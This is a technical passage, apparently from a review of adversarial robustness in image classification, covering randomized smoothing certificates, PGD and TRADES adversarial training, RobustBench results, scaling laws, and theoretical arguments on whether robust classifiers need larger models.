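Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images against L2 changes below 0.5, when no other certified defence had proved workable on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size shifts each value by only a third of one intensity step. For the other 51% of images, the smoothed network was either wrong or its answer could not be certified at that budget.

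Later methods did better by combining smoothing with adversarial training, which *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* credits with the largest L2 radii of their time. Some newer results use a different norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 85.0% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 77.0% at a radius of 3, on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all values, so a radius of 3 allows three values to go from black to white, or all 3,072 to change by a quarter of a brightness step. These percentages aren't comparable with Cohen and colleagues' 49%.

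More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If a network gives the majority label to 99% of copies at σ = 0.25, 90% at 0.5 and 70% at 1, the radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52. The base network also has to classify noisy images well, and training on noise made Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks much less accurate.

The smoothing proof doesn't depend on the classifier having layers, so it would also hold for a decision tree or a linear model. But the size of the certificate depends on how well the classifier recognises photographs through heavy noise, and the deep network provides that ability. Smoothing is therefore a good reason to add simple statistics to a deep network rather than to replace it.

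Computing the certificate is slow because nobody can calculate p exactly. The usual procedure classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower estimate of p. Even if every copy gets the same label, the number of copies limits the radius. At σ = 0.5, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error allowed, the radius is at most 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000. Therefore, 1,000 copies at that noise level cannot certify any network against an L2 change of 1.74, which is large enough to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

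According to *RRISE* (2026), using up to 100,000 copies for each of 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 108 seconds per image. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrating those predictions so that the radii hold with high probability. Most of the computation then happens before the image arrives, but the guarantee depends on the calibration instead of on fresh votes for that image.

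## Adversarial training and whether robustness requires complex models

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images and has produced most of the leading robust image classifiers. Many results that favour simpler methods come from comparing them with ordinary networks, whose accuracy under attack is close to zero at the usual perturbation budgets, rather than with adversarially trained networks, which are much harder to beat.

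### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+v),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. If a network had almost no loss under the true maximum, no permitted change could fool it. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust.

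One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the slope of that loss for every weight, and move the weights slightly downhill.
5. Throw the perturbed images away. The next time an image comes up, the weights have changed, so the attack has to start again.

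Step 4 treats each perturbed image as fixed, although the image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss still fell steadily.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by about nine. Training with an attack that needs less computation can fail to make the network robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that method produces and had no robustness against PGD.

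TRADES, the method that Hagai and Weiss compared with nearest neighbours, separates two kinds of failure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. The loss for several classes has a term for each part:

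$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+v)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and the KL divergence measures how far a second list departs from the first. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second rewards giving the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, whether or not that answer is right, and β sets the weight of this term.

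Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.4 on the perturbed one. Mądry and colleagues' loss depends only on the perturbed image and is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is 0.22 + 5 × 0.33, or about 1.90. Hagai and Weiss describe the search for v as starting from a tiny random change to the image. This change is needed because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero.

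### The strongest networks

The table shows selected entries from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list as of 2 April 2026. The attack is AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, except for TRADES, where the budget is 0.031 (about 7.9/255). WideResNet is a family of image networks, and the two numbers after the name give depth and width.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
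| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, original version | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial, with 20 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, with 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top network misclassifies 6.3% of clean images and 26.3% of attacked ones. By Zhang and colleagues' identity, the 20-point difference is boundary error, so most of the network's errors under attack are on images it classifies correctly without the attack.

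The second entry on the list adds a filter called MeanSparse to the top network. The combination scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which looks like a new record. An attack adapted to work around the filter lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the filter. The filter also appeared to improve an earlier network's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

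The leaderboard is incomplete. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy at the same budget, also under AutoAttack. They report a 3.9-point improvement over the 71.07% network, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.3 points.

On ImageNet, where the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255, the leading leaderboard entries in mid-2024 had about 59.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and just under 80% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes how the computation needed to attack every image makes larger runs difficult. The paper's largest model, trained on a dataset of about a billion web images, reached roughly 71% robust and 84% clean accuracy.

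These networks greatly change the comparison with simpler methods on photographs. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees had 41.5% clean accuracy and 25.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even without an attacker, the nearest-neighbour rule can't exceed about 75% on the ten classes, which is roughly what the best networks score under attack.

The gap nearly disappears on handwritten digits. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the same kind of trees had 97.3% clean and 87.5% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network had 98.8% and at most 89.3%. A critic who works with data like MNIST can reasonably prefer the trees, which are also easier to check.

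### What data, size and computing power buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10 to see how robustness grows. With perfect generated images, their formula for the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta'}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays however large they get.

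Larger networks were not always more robust. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and the same computing budget, reached 70.69%. The older network had been trained on too few images for its size. According to the formula, when the generated images are good, the number of weights and the number of training images should increase at about the same rate.

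Other leaderboard entries show the effect of size more directly. One team trained three networks by the same method, each with 100 million generated images. The smallest, an 18-layer network, had 58.50% robust accuracy, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%. Their clean accuracies were 87.35%, 87.50% and 88.74%. From the smallest network to the largest, robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points and clean accuracy by only 1.4, which is some of the best evidence that robust recognition of photographs needs a larger model than ordinary recognition does.

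Data mattered even more in Wu and colleagues' tests. A vision transformer trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of its training images came from an image generator, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The leaderboard doesn't count generated images as extra data because the generators learned from the CIFAR-10 training set. The original photographs therefore contained more information about robust classification than the network could extract from them directly.

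These gains may not continue for long. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and they estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude is an unreliable forecast, but it suggests that scaling up this method alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

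*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger image models generally do better under AutoAttack on ImageNet, but larger language models are not consistently more robust.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled their best network. The three classified about 64% of them correctly. If people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had left no clear picture of the original class. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the three people chose the same wrong class as the network.

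The team acknowledges that the 90% figure isn't a robust accuracy for human vision, because nobody searched for the changes that would fool these three people. Some of the errors also came from images that were hard even without the attack, since accuracy on the clean versions was only about 89%, 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. Without the invalid images, the estimate for people rises to 96.46% and the network's score to 79.49%, which leaves a gap of 17 points. Networks also still differ from people in what they accept as a cat, since Salvatore and colleagues found very high-dimensional class regions even in the most robust networks.

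The study weakens the common assumption that adversarial perturbations don't change what a picture shows. At 8/255, perturbations that fool an ordinary network are usually invisible, but fooling a robust network sometimes requires changing the picture's content.

### From one norm to another

Robustness to L-infinity attacks guarantees only a little robustness to L2 attacks, and vice versa. A change with an L2 length of 8/255 (about 0.031) alters no pixel value by more than 8/255, so a network that withstands the usual L-infinity attack on an image must also withstand L2 changes up to that length. RobustBench's L2 limit is 0.5, sixteen times as large. Conversely, withstanding every L2 change of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 2.3/255 per pixel value. Robustness beyond these limits depends on what the network learned.

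Adversarial training sometimes protects a network against kinds of perturbation it was not trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against L-infinity changes of 0.3 and found that it was still fairly accurate at an L2 budget of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to confuse a person. But they tested it with PGD, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Hagai and Weiss used an L2 budget of 1.74 to attack public CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity changes, and showed that robustness can fail badly to carry over from one norm to the other.

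Networks trained for an L2 budget do much better on it. Wu and colleagues report 97.00% accuracy on clean inputs and 86.06% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. This doesn't refute Hagai and Weiss's results at 1.74, since a network can be robust at 0.5 and fail at three times that size. The critics are right that adversarial training mostly protects against the perturbations used in training, and that the nearest-neighbour rule doesn't require choosing perturbations in advance.

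### When robust learning needs more data

The experiments don't settle whether a robust classifier has to be complex or current training is just inefficient. Several theorems address this question, but they don't all support the same answer.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. With suitably chosen noise, a single training example is enough for high clean accuracy. For robust accuracy under an L-infinity budget of ε, they proved that every learning method needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

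$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

For example, suppose each input has 3,072 values, and each value averages +1 or −1, depending on the label and a hidden pattern of signs, with noise of standard deviation 3. A learner can multiply a single training example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On new inputs, the score for the right class averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 550, so the classifier is almost always right.

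The weights also contain the noise of that one example. This noise mostly cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose changes that make it add up. If the attacker can change each value by 0.4, the score can drop by 0.4 times the sum of the absolute weights. That drop is about 3,100, enough to mislabel roughly half of the inputs. Averaging nine examples reduces the noise in the weights to 1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 1,430, and the classifier still labels nearly all of the attacked inputs correctly.

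The lower bound holds for every learner, whether it is a network, a tree or a nearest-neighbour rule, so switching to a simpler method can't avoid it. But the classifier that solves the problem, given enough data, is linear. A network can be fragile because it has seen too few examples, even when the best robust solution is simple. Schmidt and colleagues also describe data whose values are only +1 and −1. Linear classifiers need many examples of this data, but a classifier that first applies a threshold to each value needs very few. That small, well-chosen nonlinearity is enough, so the problem doesn't require a deep network.

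### Simple, accurate and fragile

Nakkiran (2019) constructed problems in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* on which some simple classifier is accurate, even with random noise. No simple classifier is adversarially robust on these problems, but a more complex one is both accurate and robust. In some of his examples, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex.

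The same conflict can arise with only linear classifiers and multiplication. Let two inputs, a and b, each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Let each of 100 further inputs equal 0.1 times the label. A linear classifier can always be right by adding up these 100 weak inputs. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can set all the weak inputs to zero, so the classifier has to rely on a and b. No straight line separates the matching pairs from the others, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, and its robust accuracy can't exceed 75%. The sign of a times b always gives the right label, because a change of 0.2 can't reverse the sign of either input.

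This example refutes any general rule that simpler models are safer, but it doesn't show that photographs resemble it. "Simple" here is also relative to a particular family of classifiers. A decision tree with two levels of questions would also solve this problem.

Mądry and colleagues studied this question experimentally. They began on MNIST with a small convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units after that, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD at a budget of 0.3, they gave every image the same label. Larger networks trained successfully, and their loss on perturbed digits kept falling as their size increased. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports the proposed explanation that robustness needs a more complicated decision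 boundary and therefore more capacity.

The collapse shows that this training method fails on small networks, but a small robust classifier could still exist, and on MNIST one probably does. Most MNIST pixels are exactly black or white, so rounding every pixel before classifying undoes most of what an attacker can do with changes of 0.3. The robust boosted trees use the same gap between black and white. CIFAR-10 pixels take every value, so this shortcut isn't available there, and the leaderboard results make it more plausible that robustness on CIFAR-10 does require more capacity.

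### The price of a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give the most general argument for large models. Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of L2 distance in the input. A low constant means that a small perturbation can't change the score much. The theorem makes the following assumptions about n training examples in d dimensions:

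- The labels are partly random, so that even someone who knew the true pattern would have an average squared error of σ².
- The inputs, scaled to a typical length of about 1, satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any slowly changing function is almost constant over most inputs. A mixture of such clusters is also allowed, if there are not too many.
- The model has p parameters of reasonable size, and its output changes smoothly as they change.

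If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least κ, then with high probability, and up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

To get below σ², the model must fit some of the randomness in the labels. A single function with Lipschitz constant K, chosen before anyone sees the data, is nearly constant by isoperimetry. It is therefore very unlikely to match the random part of the labels, with a probability that falls roughly as exp(−nd/K²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the randomness by chance, p has to be around nd/K², which rearranges into the formula.

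On CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. About 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit the 50,000 labels. With that many parameters, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least √3,072, or about 55, if κ/σ is set to 1 and constants are ignored. Lowering the bound to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 154 million.

The nearest-neighbour rule stores exactly that many numbers. It is simple to describe, but by this count it is as large as a big network, so its robustness doesn't conflict with the theorem. The theorem limits robustness only for small models that fit every training label.

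The law sets a minimum size but doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth, and ordinary networks with tens of millions of weights have almost no robust accuracy. The theorem does not apply to a heavily regularised linear model that still makes errors on its training data. Photographs also vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the relevant dimension were 20, the requirement would drop to about a million parameters, which many small networks exceed. The theorem therefore gives good reason to doubt that shrinking a model makes it safer, but it can't be relied on to estimate how large a particular model has to be.

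### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict can lie in the data. In their example, one input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others each lean very slightly towards the label, by an average of η, and together they predict it almost perfectly. An attacker who can shift every input by 2η makes all the weak ones lean the wrong way. They proved that any classifier with a clean error rate of δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

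$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\,\delta$$

so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong input has 95% of both, as long as the attacker can't reverse that input.

This is the theoretical result most favourable to the critics, because the robust classifier is a single threshold and the fragile one uses thousands of inputs. But the threshold is robust because it ignores the weak inputs, not because it is simple. A linear classifier fitted in the ordinary way is also simple, and it would use them. Adversarial training tries to teach a network to ignore these inputs too.

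The conflict is even stronger when the label alternates over distances as short as the attacker's perturbation budget, as in the examples from Zhang and colleagues and from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are well separated. They measured the L-infinity distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair was 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. If all possible images of the classes are separated like the ones in the dataset, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at that budget. They constructed one that works like the nearest-neighbour rule but has access to every possible image of each class.

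Photographs outside the sample may lie closer together than those in it, and Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images show that a change of 8/255 can occasionally create a convincing picture of another class. But such cases are far too few to explain why the best network fails on a quarter of the test set.

The measured loss of clean accuracy has also shrunk. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. By 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 lost only 2.3 points, from 94.78% to 92.44%, and had much higher robust accuracy than the earlier network. Wu and colleagues found almost no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when they raised β in TRADES from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

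More data is probably the main reason. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES in which an ordinary network first labels extra images, and the robust network then learns to match those labels and keep its predictions stable under attack. If the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues believe, the remaining conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how classifiers learn, not from the images. Possible causes include limited data and, as Nakkiran suggested, classifiers that are too simple to be both accurate and robust. A robust classifier that just compares distances may still exist, as the critics claim, but nobody has enough photographs to build it from raw pixels.
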